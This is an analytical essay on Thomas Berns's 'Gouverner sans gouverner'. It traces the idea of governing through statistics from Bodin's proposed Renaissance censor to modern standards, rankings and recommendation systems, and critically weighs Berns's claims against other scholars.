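# Thomas Berns's "Gouverner sans gouverner" and the political archaeology of statistics

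## What does "governing without governing" mean?

*Gouverner sans gouverner. Une archéologie politique de la statistique* ("Governing without governing: a political archaeology of statistics") is a book by the Belgian political philosopher Thomas Berns, which Presses universitaires de France published in 2009. It is about the origin of statistics, particularly a handful of writers of the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries who wanted rulers to count their subjects and their subjects' goods. Berns argues that these writers were working out an odd way of governing people, in which those who govern give few orders and claim only to record what is already there. He thinks much of present-day government works this way too, from technical standards and rankings to the recommendations of online shops.

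Berns teaches at the Université libre de Bruxelles and came to statistics through his work on law. In *Violence de la loi à la Renaissance* (2000), he argued that, for Machiavelli and Montaigne, law arises from conflict and accident but is still binding. In *Souveraineté, droit et gouvernementalité* (2005), he turned to Jean Bodin, the French jurist who put sovereignty, the supreme power to make law for everyone in a territory, at the centre of political theory.

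Corruption, in the old sense of a slow decay of morals and institutions, connects these books to the one on statistics. Berns explains how in *Poverty, and the Idea of "Census" at the End of the Renaissance*. For Machiavelli, a republic could always become corrupt, and politics was more or less the effort to resist that. The theorists of sovereignty who displaced this view at the end of the century defined politics in a way that excluded corruption, but corruption persisted and somebody still had to deal with it. Berns found the answer in Bodin, one of these theorists, who in the last book of his *République* called for the return of the Roman censor, the magistrate who counted citizens and judged their morals.

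Berns also came to the book through work on contemporary regulation. *Responsabilité des entreprises et corégulation* (Berns, Docquir and colleagues, 2007) had examined corporate responsibility and co-regulation, the sharing of rule-making between public authorities and companies. In 2008 the Perelman Centre, the Brussels university's centre for the philosophy of law, ran a seminar on "governing by norms". Berns's essay *Gouverner sans fin, ou quand le réel nous gouverne*, which continues the seminar's discussions and takes up theses from the book, describes the change he had in mind. The old model of governing was the command, which an authority issued in general and definitive terms and could enforce. Now people also live among reports, evaluations and rankings, each specific to its field. Those who run these devices constantly adjust them, often need no outside sanction, and present them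 as if they grew out of the activity they regulate. Berns calls all of these "norms", and laws too.

### Government and sovereignty

Most of the book's vocabulary comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984), who used "government" to mean much more than the running of states. De Becker (2017), in *Défaire l'évidence de la gouvernementalité algorithmique*, a master's thesis that relies heavily on Berns, recalls that Foucault wanted to keep the word's broad sixteenth-century sense, which covered any considered way of directing what individuals or groups might do. Berns (2013), in *Rendre la révolte impossible*, defines government as structured action on individual and collective behaviour, whatever the source of that action. In this sense, a priest hearing confession governs, and so does a company. In Ouishare's *Govern by numbers to rule better*, an interview from 2018 or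 later, Berns remarks that Google and Amazon are better examples of government than the French state under Emmanuel Macron.

Governmentality is Foucault's word for the knowledge, techniques and reasoning by which people direct conduct in this way. He developed the idea to counter the habit of modelling all power on law. On that model, as Berns summarises it, power is something a sovereign holds or hands over, it takes the form of a rule from above, and it mostly forbids. Foucault set discipline and security beside law, and in his 1978 lectures he illustrated all three with theft. Lawmakers forbid theft and fix a penalty. Those who discipline watch people, train them, and try to correct the thief. Those who think in terms of security ask how much theft there usually is, what it would cost to reduce it, and what rate a society can live with. Berns adds that law, discipline and security are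 better understood as ingredients of all power than as successive ages of it. Asking about the usual rate of theft requires something like statistics, and Berns places the idea of statistics within governmentality, outside sovereignty.

Bodin himself distinguished "l'estat" from "gouvernement", which gives Berns a partial answer to anyone who suspects him of reading a twentieth-century distinction back into old texts. By the state Bodin meant the form that sovereignty takes, and by government how offices, profits and honours are distributed, which can vary while the sovereign stays the same. This sense of government is much narrower than Foucault's, so the distinction doesn't settle the matter. But it does show that Bodin's theory had room for something political besides sovereignty, and this is where Berns places the census.

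### What an archaeology looks for

"Archaeology" is Foucault's term too. He subtitled *Les mots et les choses* (1966) "an archaeology of the human sciences". For Berns, it means searching old texts for the assumptions that first made it possible to think of statistics as a way of governing.

An ordinary history of statistics follows methods and institutions. De Becker's example, for comparison with Berns, is Alain Desrosières, a French statistician who became a leading historian of the subject. Desrosières traced how the word "statistics" went from meaning the descriptive study of states to naming a mathematical discipline by the First World War. He also studied the conventions by which officials and scholars agree to treat different things as equivalent so that they can count them. Berns refers his readers elsewhere for a general history. He calls his own material the prehistory of statistics,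 and asks what people had to take for granted before counting a population could seem like a good way of directing it. Their assumptions included that vices too small or too private for any court can add up to the ruin of a state, and that honest people have no reason to mind being seen.

This changes how Berns reads the census projects. According to De Becker's account of the book, historians have generally treated them as a material precondition for the later sciences, and as the expression of a prince's wish to master his territory and his subjects. In this view, the subjects are passive. Berns thinks the writers who proposed the census wanted information, but also expected people to start regulating themselves once they knew that an official was looking at them.

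Berns's claim is about what became thinkable, and texts are the right evidence for that. A text of the 1570s can prove that somebody had the idea of governing by counting, and can show which arguments he thought would persuade. The method can't establish whether any official carried out the count, or whether being counted made anyone behave better.

### The two theses

The editors at Ouishare summarize the book in two theses, which Berns then develops in his answers. The first is that transparency, as a political and moral idea, comes out of the Renaissance and the first attempts at a census. The second is that people who govern from the real, and so hold back from governing it, end up governing more than anyone before them.

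In *Le reste de la transparence*, Berns and Frémineur (2018) distinguish transparency from publicity. Publicity is a limited principle that applies to specific acts, such as the text of a statute or the verdict of a court, and always leaves some private spaces protected. People who call for transparency want the whole of reality to be visible all the time, and they rely on the goodwill of the people on view, where a lawmaker would rely on obligation. Berns dates this demand to some four centuries before computers. He tells Ouishare that the Renaissance planners already drew on a morality of light to argue that good citizens with nothing to hide can only wish to be seen, and he hears the same argument from Google and Facebook. The resemblance is striking, but it doesn't establish that the modern argument descends from the Renaissance one, since people could easily have arrived at such a simple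 argument independently.

The claim about power turns on a preposition. Berns puts it in a sentence: "Where the law governs the real, statistics govern from the real." To govern the real is to treat it as a matter for decision. Somebody settles how things are to be, and could have settled it otherwise. To govern from the real is to start with what people already do, collect it, and let the collected facts do the directing. (An illustration, which is not Berns's: a ministry can decree how long hospitals may keep a patient after an operation. Or it can publish the average stay at every hospital and wait for the managers at the slow end of the table to do something about it. The ministry has then decreed nothing about hospital stays, and they get shorter anyway.)

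Berns finds this double character in the earliest census projects. A register is immediately useful as an administrative tool, and it also gives a ruler knowledge on which to base policy. The Renaissance writers added a moral purpose. They believed that the worst corruption occurred inside the household. The law, being general, had trouble following the details of individual lives there, but a census could record them.

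### Why the title is not a contradiction

In a note to *Rendre la révolte impossible*, Berns writes that "governing without governing" in no way means an absence of governing, and that there has never been so much of it. He means that the power to govern now comes from restraint, from an "apparent" concern to stick to the real.

The title is coherent because it uses "governing" in two senses. The first is Foucault's broad sense of directing what people do. The second is the sovereign's sense of deciding how things should be and imposing that decision. The title therefore means something like "directing conduct without commanding it".

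Berns's stronger claim in the note is that rulers have more power because they command less. A command has an author, so the people who receive it can ask who decided and why, and can argue, disobey or vote the author out. A norm that passes for a description appears to have no author and no decision behind it, so people have little to argue with. It also looks harmless, and because few people see a need to limit a practice that seems only to report what is there, such practices spread into areas of life where a law would have met resistance. Berns calls this governing "sans fin", meaning both without end and without a purpose.

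The word "apparent" in the note is also important, because Berns does not concede that these norms actually copy reality. He says in the same article that it matters little whether they are objective, because their power comes from the claim that they are.

Governing without governing can involve a great deal of activity, which distinguishes it from laissez-faire. According to De Becker, Berns separates present-day neoliberal government from classical liberalism because classical liberals took the market to be a natural fact and left it alone, whereas neoliberals think that someone has to keep building it and shaping people to fit it. Those who govern without governing stop presenting themselves as deciding. This approach rests on a view of society that Berns finds from David Hume onwards, in which common life already exists and runs by itself. Social contract theorists had supposed that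 people must first institute it by agreement.

Berns offers no measure to support the claim that we have "never been governed so much", and it is hard to think what one would look like. Part of the claim follows from the definition. Once "government" includes every structured influence on behaviour, a world full of rankings and recommendations almost automatically contains more of it than a world with only princes and priests. The rest is a more plausible, empirical claim that statistical techniques now cover nearly all of reality and affect nearly all behaviour, at a level of detail no legislator could manage. This wide reach doesn't establish how strong each influence is, since even a book recommendation that someone ignores counts as government in Berns's sense, though a weak form of it.

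### The order of the book and its first readers

De Becker follows the book with page references that make its order fairly clear. De Becker also thanks Berns for the inspiration, so this is a sympathetic account. Berns begins, on roughly pages 6 to 11, with contemporary norms and the ideal of governing from the real. He introduces the Roman censor on page 13, along with the fear of corruption that made the office attractive to Renaissance authors. Bodin's proposal takes up much of pages 69 to 86, and in the 130s Berns turns to Bodin's reply to those who objected to being counted.

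Berns comes to John Graunt only after that, around page 141, though many histories of statistics begin with him. Graunt was a London tradesman whose study of the city's death records appeared in 1662. He hoped that his "shopkeeper's arithmetic" would serve an honest and harmless politics. Berns takes the word "harmless" seriously. His own term for a government that keeps itself from governing too much is "mediocrity", in the older sense of moderation.

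Pieret discussed the book at the university in Liège in March 2010, in *Table ronde autour de "Gouverner sans gouverner" (Th. Berns)* (2010). His review, *Compte rendu du livre de Thomas Berns : Gouverner sans gouverner* (2011), appeared in the *International Journal for the Semiotics of Law*.

Desrosières also responded to the idea in his posthumous *Prouver et gouverner*. De Becker reports that he called governing from the real a bold shortcut but an interesting intuition, then restated it as the claim that statistics and randomised experiments create reality, and that a "realist" government acts on that reality as though it had no alternative. His version differs from Berns's. Desrosières held that quantifying means first agreeing on conventions and then measuring, so a critic can always reopen the agreement. Berns is interested in the case where the numbers look so much like the world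 that nobody thinks to ask what was agreed, or by whom.

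## Why did Renaissance writers want to count people?

War gave rulers an obvious reason to want numbers. A prince who knew how many soldiers, ships and taxpayers he had could judge whether he had the means to fight. Berns begins *Poverty, and the Idea of "Census"* with this sort of counting, mainly to distinguish it from another sort that he finds in texts from the 1570s onwards.

### The secret book and the public office

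Berns takes his military example from a collection of political maxims that appeared in France in 1576. One of them praises the emperor Augustus for knowing his empire as well as any father knows his household, because he kept a register in his own hand of the citizens and allies under arms, the ships, the provinces, the taxes and the yearly expenses. At the end of the century, Scipione Ammirato, official historian to the grand dukes of Tuscany, gave princes the same advice, with a comparison from banking. Great merchants kept a "libro segreto", a short summary of everything they owned, and did not let every clerk handle it. For Berns, the state in such bookkeeping is still only the state of the prince's possessions, and the prince observes without being observed in return.

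The Roman censors worked differently. Catteeuw (2008), in *Dénombrer pour mieux gouverner*, describes how, roughly every five years from the sixth to the first century BC, the head of each Roman family declared his name, age, trade, wife, children, slaves and property. The censors valued the property to fix his taxes, military duties and place in the civic order. This was the *census*. They also judged how people lived, which was the *censura*, and could put a man in a lower class than his wealth entitled him to. The citizen had to describe himself, knowing that an official would examine the description. Berns calls this knowledge "public or at least institutionalized" and says that it creates reciprocity, which the secret book did not.

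The contrast is a good one, but the same people could hold both ideas. The collection that includes praise for Augustus's private register also includes a recommendation for a full Roman census of towns, lands, inhabitants and goods. Descendre (2008) points out in *‘Connaître les hommes’, ‘soumettre les consciences’, ‘voir toute chose’* that Ammirato, the source for the secret book, wrote a whole chapter in praise of the censor. Ammirato complained that the law punished thieves, murderers and forgers but left the showy, the lustful and the lazy alone.

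### Bodin's censor

According to Berns, Bodin's *République*, also from 1576, contains the first structured call to bring the office back. In the last book, Bodin turns from sovereignty to what the members of a commonwealth have in common, such as the treasury, taxes and coinage, and he starts with the census.

Bodin gives the census three purposes in *The six books of a common-weale*, Richard Knolles's English version of 1606. It counts the citizens and records their condition, values their goods, and helps with the "well governing and awing of the subject". He lists many benefits. Rulers would know how many men they could send to war, settle in colonies or put to work on fortifications, and how much food a town would need in a siege. A record of everyone's age would alone prevent "a million" lawsuits about who was still a minor. Francis I had already ordered parish priests to register births,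 but Bodin says they kept the registers badly.

Bodin's most careful argument is about tax. He says that the rich pass their share on to the poor, that unequal burdens cause riots, and that nobody can settle the complaints without knowing what people own. In Provence the inhabitants declared their property in 1471, and the declarations later showed that the clergy and nobility were overburdening the commoners. The Parlement of Paris eventually ordered everyone, whatever their rank, to pay according to that register. Registers also go out of date. The crown surveyed Church benefices in 1516, and by the time Bodin wrote, one holder might pay more than half his income in tithes while another paid less than a thirtieth.

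Bodin also wanted the census to serve discipline. One of its greatest benefits, he says, is that officials would learn how each person earned a living. They could then expel vagabonds, idlers, thieves and cheats, whom he compares to drones eating the bees' honey. He describes these people as walking in darkness and says the censor would have them "seen, noted and known". He also wants censors to watch over schoolmasters, stage comedies, which he considers a plague, and music. There they should protect the plainer modes from the embellishments that he says turn musicians into "fools or mad men". The historian Lucia Bianchin, whom Descendre quotes, wrote that Bodin risked giving the censor a potentially unlimited field of action.

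### A power without a court

Bodin wanted a censor as well as courts because, he says, laws punish only the offences that disturb the public peace, and the most detestable vices, such as treachery, drunkenness, gambling and sexual licence, never come to judgment. He adds that in antiquity fathers had the power of life and death over their children, as masters did over their slaves. Heads of families had since lost this power, so the censor would partly take the ancient father's place, dealing with disobedient children and badly run marriages.

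But Bodin wanted the censor to have no jurisdiction. He feared lawsuits would entangle the office, and that a censor who could also pass sentence might become a tyrant. The Roman censors had needed only "a look, a word, and a dash with a pen", and Cicero had said that their judgment did no more than make people blush.

This could work where a law would not. A court has to wait for a definite act, find a rule that forbids it, and hear proof, but the censor can object to conduct that breaks no rule. He also comes back every few years, so people who expect him have time to change their behavior before he arrives and do most of the correcting themselves. Berns describes a power that "permanently incites", whereas the law punishes only from time to time, and he thinks it leads society to control itself through public opinion.

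Berns refers here to Dominique Reynié's essay "Le regard souverain" ("The sovereign gaze", 1992), and he owes it a good deal. Catteeuw cites the same essay, along with a 1997 article by Michel Senellart on Bodin, for the view that the censor's office combined information with control. The idea that the censor begins where the law stops was also in circulation. Bianchin's 2005 book on early modern theories of censorship is called *Dove non arriva la legge* ("Where the law does not reach"). Berns doesn't cite it in the article, and the overlap doesn't prove that he borrowed from it, but neither idea is original to him. His own contribution lies more in using them to trace a line from Bodin's censor to present-day norms.

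He also makes the power sound milder than it was, since it relied on penalties and force as well as shame. According to Bodin, senators trembled before the censors because they could lose their seats, horsemen because they could lose their horses and rank, and simple citizens because they could be moved to a lower class of taxpayers. The declaration was also compulsory, and Catteeuw recalls Livy's report that under King Servius Tullius people who refused the census faced prison and even death. Bodin also wanted to banish vagabonds, which requires more than watching them.

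The censor's mark was reversible, which does support Berns. A court's verdict could make a man "infamous" and bar him from office for good, but the censor's "ignominy" affected only his name. A man the censor had marked could ask the people to restore him, win another office, or wait five years for the next censors. Gaius Geta lost his seat in the Senate and later became a censor himself.

### Who is afraid of the light?

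In a footnote, Berns lists three objections to the census. Opponents said it violated the private sphere, broke the biblical ban on counting the people, and confused the household with the state, which Aristotle had kept apart.

The biblical objection rested on the story of King David, who numbered Israel and brought a plague on it. Bodin replies that God had twice ordered Moses to take a count, so counting can't be a sin in itself. David's fault was to forget the silver offering that the law required for each person. Bodin thinks David committed a worse fault by trusting in his legions and counting only the men who could bear arms. This would support Berns, since it condemns the purely military count, but Bodin says a page later that the count God commanded was also of men fit to carry arms, aged twenty and over.

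Early in the work, Bodin says that Aristotle had no good reason to separate household management from politics, since every commonwealth grows out of families and the family is one of its principal parts. Anyone who accepts this already accepts that the state may take an interest in the household, so the census needs no special defence.

The argument Berns cares most about is Bodin's answer to the complaint about privacy. Opponents said it was neither good nor decent to lay open the secrets of families, or the affairs of merchants, whose business depended largely on credit. Bodin replies that only "cooseners & deceiuers" (cheats) object to having their lives laid open. Good people, he says, don't fear the light and will always be glad to have their condition, wealth and way of living known. He tells how the Roman tribune Livius Drusus, when his architect offered to build him a house that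 nobody could see into, asked instead for one that everybody could see into.

This has some force as an argument about tax. The people who fought hardest against declaring property were often those who gained by hiding it. Bodin gives the example of Rome, where usurers and rich citizens stopped six censors in a single year from doing their job, and the tribunes said openly that the senators were afraid of what the registers would show about debt.

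The argument that honest people have nothing to fear from a census is bad as a general argument, for reasons that can mostly be found in the chapter itself. A solvent merchant may become insolvent if his creditors learn that he is short of cash this month, even though he has cheated nobody. Bodin doesn't answer this objection. He asks why a good creditor should fear to have his contracts seen, but the person at risk is the debtor. He also considers the worry that a census would expose the poor to scorn and the rich to envy, which he calls the greatest argument anyone can bring. He replies that people will stop envying those who only seem rich and mocking those who only seem poor. This doesn't help those who really are poor, and there he resorts to saying that wise lawmakers never regarded scorn or envy.

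He presents his ugliest example as a success. When Pericles had the citizens of Athens counted, officials found 13,360 citizens and 5,000 strangers who had been passing as citizens, and the Athenians sold the strangers into slavery. The strangers did have something to hide, but the danger the register posed to them depended on people's decisions about who counted as a citizen and what the city did to those who didn't.

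It also matters who holds the censor's office. Bodin says that only tyrants, thieves and bankrupts ever hated it, and he counts the emperor Domitian among the tyrants. Yet he also records that Domitian took no survey but called himself perpetual censor, so Domitian evidently didn't object to judging other people's morals. Bodin denies the censor any jurisdiction for fear of tyranny, which suggests that honest people could have reason to fear a censor too.

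His reply holds up despite all this mainly because it treats the objection as evidence against whoever raises it. He says there is no reason to ask the wicked whether there should be censors, which implies that anyone who still objects is wicked.

### What became of the idea

Three later writers took up the censor, and in Berns's reading two of them lost the part that interests him.

Justus Lipsius, a humanist from the Low Countries, recommends a census in his *Politica* as the one way to make taxes equal. It would show everybody's property, rank, age and trade "as in a picture". He treats the censorship of morals separately, and there he discusses idleness and luxury in money, buildings, banquets and clothes. He adds that the prince must submit to censorship too, and that it has to correct morals gradually. Berns likes this last point, because slow and constant pressure distinguishes the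 censor from the law. But he thinks Lipsius failed to see that a census can itself be a form of moral discipline.

Johannes Althusius, the Calvinist political theorist, drops the counting. In his *Politica* of 1614, the censors are the presbytery, the church's body of elders, and they deal with morals, excessive riches and idleness. Berns's explanation is that Althusius thought of politics as the art of associating people, and in his theory nobody ever faces the state as a lone individual. People already governed by their families, guilds and parishes have less need of an official to register them. If this is right, the census appeals most to a writer who imagines a sovereign ruling a mass of separate subjects.

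Antoine de Montchrestien reunited the two halves in his *Traicté de l'oeconomie politique* of 1615, one of the founding works of political economy. He borrows heavily from Bodin, including the vices that never come to judgment and the ideal of light, and openly states that the aim is to expose household secrets. Everyone would declare his income so that the king would know what he can and should undertake.

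Montchrestien's main addition concerns the poor. He thought charity to the "true poor" was an absolute duty, but that alms encouraged "importunate beggars" in their laziness. The census would separate the two groups so that officials could help the true poor and drive out the beggars. Berns says that this makes poverty an object of science.

A register alone can show what a man owns and what trade he follows, but not whether an unemployed man would work if someone offered him a job. Montchrestien wants to banish those who wouldn't, so an official has to decide who they are.

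### Spies and confessors

Other writers of the same years were just as keen for rulers to know their subjects. Descendre studies the Italian theorists of "reason of state", the knowledge of how to found, keep and enlarge a dominion. The leading theorist, Giovanni Botero, was a former Jesuit who also advised the Congregation of the Index, the Roman body that banned books. Neither Botero nor his follower Girolamo Frachetta took up the ancient Roman office of censor. Descendre suspects that it was too closely tied to Bodin, whom Rome was condemning, and perhaps also to Calvinist Geneva.

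These writers preferred to use spies. Botero reports a courtier's remark that a king who wanted the truth should be deaf, so that nobody could lie to him, and should stand on a very high tower and see everything in a mirror. Since this is impossible, he should use spies and go about in disguise. Frachetta adds that subjects will esteem and fear their princes once they believe their princes know everything that happens. The clergy dealt with the conscience. Botero held that Christianity puts minds and consciences in the prince's power, as well as bodies and goods. Descendre takes him to mean confession and spiritual direction, though Botero names no particular practice.

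Descendre sees all this as a development of Bodin's programme by writers who rejected his model, and that seems fair. But it is awkward for Berns, because Frachetta's subjects behave themselves when they think someone is watching, the effect Berns attributes to the census, even though nobody has counted them. Botero did count people. In 1588 he published an estimate of the population of ancient Rome, which Catteeuw retraces. He started from a reported figure of about 100,000 citizens, raised it to 400,000 to include women, children, shopkeepers and outsiders, and reached about two million by adding foreigners and slaves. Berns says that in the statistical project "the quantitative and moral stakes go hand in hand". This is true of Bodin and Montchrestien, but Botero's calculation involved no moral inspection, and he left morals to the priests.

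Bodin himself was willing to separate them. At the end of his chapter, he leaves it to wiser people to decide whether the censorship of morals should belong to the state or the Church, but says it would be better to give the bishops both kinds of censorship than to lose the institution. This passage, which Berns doesn't discuss in the article, suggests that Bodin cared more about the discipline than about who kept the register.

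### Subjects, but not yet a population

Berns writes of the "knowledge of the population" that a census would give, though "population" may be too modern a word. Paltrinieri (2025), in the journal *Astérion*, examines Machiavelli, Bodin and Botero, and finds that all three asked how a state can have many flourishing inhabitants. They lacked a modern concept of population, chiefly because they saw no way to influence human reproduction directly and considered it God's business. Botero came nearest, with a policy of encouraging marriage and the raising of children. In an earlier conference paper, *Savoirs du corps, savoirs du nombre* (2013), Paltrinieri dated the sudden emergence of "population" as a category in France to the mid-eighteenth century.

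The difference matters for what sort of ancestor Bodin is. In Foucault's example of theft, the statistical question was how much theft there usually is, whereas Bodin wants to find the thieves. His register lists people by name, with each person's age, trade and fortune, and for most of his purposes the total is incidental. He does need totals for provisioning a town, and he reads old ones with some skill. He notes that the Roman count fell from 270,000 to 137,000 during the wars with Hannibal, takes the difference as a measure of the dead, and uses it to work out that the figures can't have included women. The chapter therefore contains some statistical reasoning, but the moral control doesn't come from it, and Berns's argument needs the two to be more closely connected than they are.

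### What a proposal can prove

Bodin could cite real counts, but they were mostly about money. The people of Provence declared their property for tax, and the survey of benefices was for tithes. He could also cite real supervisors of morals. Geneva had its elders, and in 1566 Venice appointed three magistrates for "the well living of the citizens", avoiding the title of censor because it sounded too harsh in a city of pleasures. He mentions that Venice, Genoa and Lucca sometimes enrolled their people as well, but he describes no modern case in which one officer counted people and thereby improved them, and he relies on Rome for that example.

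Rome was not much like Bodin's description of it. Bur explains in *Censure et autorité à Rome* that Rome had some 250,000 citizens by the early third century BC, too many for the censors to inspect them all. Most people made a sworn declaration to a clerk and kept their place. The censors reserved their close attention for the elite, and one senator lost his seat for kissing his wife in public. Bur argues that the censors were ranking citizens, not filling gaps left by the courts, as an older view held. By removing two or three per cent of senators at each census, they reassured everyone else that the remaining senators deserved to rule. Bodin kept the trembling senators in his account, but he most wanted to see, note and know vagabonds, which turned an inspection of the powerful largely into one of the poor.

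If Bodin misread the Romans, this helps Berns in one way, because the idea of governing a whole people by registering it then belongs more to the 1570s than to antiquity, as anyone writing an archaeology of that period would hope. Catteeuw, who knows the same texts, is still reluctant to call the ancient censor even a distant ancestor of today's census-taker, but thinks that counting helped to build the modern state.

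It doesn't support the claim that the censor's gaze "generates knowledge and discipline", which was something Bodin hoped for. Bur thinks the Roman system depended on a city small enough for people to know one another, and that it would have been hardly usable in a monarchy with a hereditary nobility, which France was. Bur knows of nobody who imitated it. The best modern evidence of improved conduct in Bodin's chapter is Geneva. He says the elders there kept people in such awe that few offences went unpunished, but he doesn't say that they counted anybody.

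## How can a norm govern by claiming only to describe?

Bodin's census required a censor, a visible official. Few of the present-day norms that interest Berns have such an official, and he thinks this makes them stronger. He explains how they work in *Gouverner sans fin* and *Rendre la révolte impossible*, which share several paragraphs.

### An order that is already there

Hobbes, a social contract theorist, thought that people without a sovereign would be at war with one another, so somebody had to decide on an order. In the view Berns traces to Hume, people already have an order without a sovereign. Berns mentions Hume only in a clause, but he probably has in mind something like Hume's example of two men rowing a boat. They row in time without having promised to, because each gains by it as long as the other does the same. A ruler who sees society this way has little to create. He can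 find out what people already do, define it, and make it a bit more regular.

Berns calls both views pathological and isn't nostalgic for the contract. Theorists of sovereignty had to assume that reality was chaos until the sovereign arrived, and those who govern from the real have to assume that it is in working order. Hume is an awkward predecessor for the second group because he complained that writers on morals pass from "is" to "ought" without explaining how, and anyone who governs by describing relies on people not noticing that step.

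### How a decision comes to look like a fact

A norm can govern by defining something. Berns's example is the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). He quotes a 1998 European directive that defines a standard as a specification that a recognised body has approved but that nobody is obliged to follow. Paper sizes are another example, though not one Berns uses. An A4 sheet measures 210 by 297 millimetres because a standards committee chose those dimensions. For most people who use it, A4 is now simply what a sheet of paper is. A company may legally sell a printer that takes some other size, but it will sell very few. In a passage Berns quotes, the European Commission seemed pleased that standards have this kind of influence. It wrote that people generally don't notice how many goods and services standards cover, and compared standards to "invisible forces" that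 keep things in good order.

Authorities can also get people to supply the description themselves. Companies, research centres and individuals report on their own activities, and others use the reports to evaluate and rank them. Berns, who wrote two articles on this with Gaëlle Jeanmart, compares it to confession. The decision is made in designing the form, when somebody chooses the headings that everyone else will fill in with facts. If a research centre has to state each year how many articles it published, its director will probably infer that it should publish more, even though nobody has ordered it to. Berns adds that reporting acts on one person and on a multitude at once, because even the most intimate account of oneself also contributes to a curve or a trend.

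A norm can also come from statistics, as an average, a ranking or, more recently, a correlation that a computer finds without a prior hypothesis. Desrosières (2012), in *Est-il bon, est-il méchant?*, describes a European case. Member states wanted to coordinate their social policies, which lie outside the Union's explicit powers, so they agreed on common indicators and targets, such as an employment rate of 70 per cent, and on publishing how each country compared. The results are not binding, but publishing them puts pressure on governments. Politicians choose the indicators and describe them in a few words. They leave the "details", including what counts as employment or homelessness, to statisticians, and newspaper readers see a country's rank without seeing the choices that produced it.

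When a norm is presented as a statistical description, people can still dispute whether the figures are accurate. But they have a much harder time arguing that somebody should have chosen differently, because nobody appears to have made a choice.

### A rule that leaves room for disobedience

Where Foucault stressed that law forbids, Berns stresses that lawmakers build a law around the possibility of disobedience. They put it into words in an assembly where opponents can answer back, publish it before applying it, and attach a penalty, and the accused gets a fair trial. Berns borrows from Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher who held that law has an internal morality of eight principles, among them that laws should be public, intelligible, stable and possible to follow. These guarantees would be pointless for a rule that nobody could break. Even the offender contributes, since a trial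 continues the argument about what the law means.

Berns thinks that lawmakers made behaviour fit norms, and that those who run the newer norms do the reverse. He sums up their programme as disciplining the norms instead of the individuals. Often nobody can state the norm because it keeps changing, and the companies behind the main search engines keep theirs secret, supposedly so that people will go on behaving naturally. According to Berns, disobedience is no longer possible, because any departure from the norm immediately leads to a revision of it. The whole environment is constantly rearranged to suit each person's inclinations, so anyone who tried to escape would be denying his own reality.

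Suppose the law fixes the speed limit on one road at 50 km/h. On another, the road authority measures how fast people drive and sets the limit at the speed that 85 out of 100 drivers do not exceed, which is 58 km/h. If everyone on both roads then starts driving 5 km/h faster, the first limit stays at 50 and more drivers are probably breaking it. On the second road, the authority measures again and raises the limit to 63, so the same drivers are over the limit as before, by the same margin. Drivers can't collectively defy the second limit by speeding, because it rises with their speed.

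The second limit also looks as if nobody had decided it, although somebody chose 85 and could have chosen 70 or 95. Somebody also chose to measure drivers and leave out the people waiting to cross. If residents complain about the traffic, an official can still reply that the limit only reflects how people drive.

A lone driver can still disobey. If he does 80 on the second road before everyone speeds up, he is over the limit and the police can fine him. His speed doesn't affect the rule, because he was already among the fastest 15 and the authority would still come up with 58 if he did 120. So the claim that any deviation leads to a revision is false for this road, where enough people have to deviate to shift the figure.

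Berns's claim would hold for a single person if the norm adapted to that person alone. He tells Ouishare that Amazon calculates a unique selection of books for each reader. A reader who ignores the suggested novels and buys a cookbook hasn't disobeyed anybody, and next time Amazon can suggest cookbooks. The claim would also hold if the authority rebuilt the road so that no car could exceed 58. But this wouldn't depend on description, since a legislature that had chosen 50 arbitrarily could build a road like that too. Berns mentions the revised norm and the rearranged environment in one sentence, as if they were the same thing.

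Berns's claim that norms now follow behaviour fits standards and reports badly. A manufacturer can ignore a standard and lose customers, and a university can refuse to send in its figures, but nobody revises the standard in response. Berns makes the claim while discussing automated statistics, where it is most plausible, but as a general statement it is too broad for his own three examples. The loss of a hearing does carry over to them. A driver who breaks the 50 km/h law can tell a court that the limit is unlawful, while the reader with the cookbook has nobody to complain to and no obvious grievance.

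### Fantasy or triviality?

Berns himself raises the objection that norms would be a fantasy if they really merged with reality until nobody could see them, and trivial if they prescribed only what people already do, like an order to drive as you drive. He says it would be common sense to doubt that anyone could govern effectively this way.

Berns replies that "effective" has changed its meaning. When norms no longer come from a single sovereign, people produce a great many of them, and rival ways of certifying, ranking and measuring compete as if on a market. Parodying Hobbes, he calls this a new state of nature, in which the war is between norms. An effective norm is one that ends the war by getting people to converge on it, whatever it contains. A4 paper, for example, succeeds wherever everybody uses it, whether or not it is a better shape than the slightly different sheet used in North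 American offices.

This works for paper, where most of the benefit comes from everyone doing the same thing. It works less well for rankings, whose promoters usually want hospitals or universities to improve. A simpler answer to the charge of triviality is that a description of a group isn't trivial to its members. A driver who learns that 85 of 100 people stay below 58 may slow down.

Isabelle Bruno and Emmanuel Didier take this further in *Benchmarking* (2013), a study of how managers compare organisations by numbers. In *Des chiffres en lutte*, Pilmis recounts their argument that managers who compare reality with itself make it permanently disappointing. There is always a better performer somewhere, which creates a "race without a finish line". This makes Berns's claim more than trivial, but it also conflicts with part of it, because people in such a race do adapt their behaviour to the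 norm, a relation Berns thought had been reversed.

A description also doesn't determine whether a figure should rise or fall, so someone has to decide. Desrosières reports that the French police and the gendarmerie, which share responsibility for road safety, both chose the share of breath tests that came out positive as an indicator for their work on drink-driving. The police wanted the share to go up, while the gendarmes wanted it to go down. Both goals make sense, since a high share may mean that officers are stopping the right cars, and a low share may mean that fewer people are driving drunk.

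### Who benefits?

Berns twice admits that he has set aside the commercial, political and security interests behind these norms. He thought it more urgent to explain why the norms spread, and he argues that they spread because they look harmless. He contrasts his approach with the Marxist habit of exposing hidden interests and the liberal concern with informed consent, and thinks that both overlook the power of the norms themselves.

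This emphasis is reasonable, but it leaves out what one needs to know to judge whether the norms have the power Berns gives them. Desrosières opens his article with a scene from a book by the journalist Florence Aubenas. An adviser at the French employment agency explains that he has been told the unemployment figures must improve whatever happens. The agency therefore calls a group of unemployed people to a meeting, expecting some of them not to turn up, and strikes the absentees off the register. They can sign on again afterwards, but for a few days the figures are lower. The description governs very little here, because the agency's staff adjusted it to obey an ordinary order from above.

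Statisticians call the general problem Goodhart's law, after the Bank of England adviser who formulated it in 1975: once people use a measure as a target, it stops being a good measure. This is partly compatible with Berns's argument, because he never said that the norms were accurate. But his argument requires people to keep believing that they are, and Goodhart is a clear example of someone who didn't.

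Powerful people can also avoid being measured. Pilmis recounts how the French president's office launched a plan in January 2008 to grade government ministers by their results, which the government soon dropped. If adherence to reality were enough to make a norm powerful, such a norm should have worked on ministers too.

### Numbers that people can reopen

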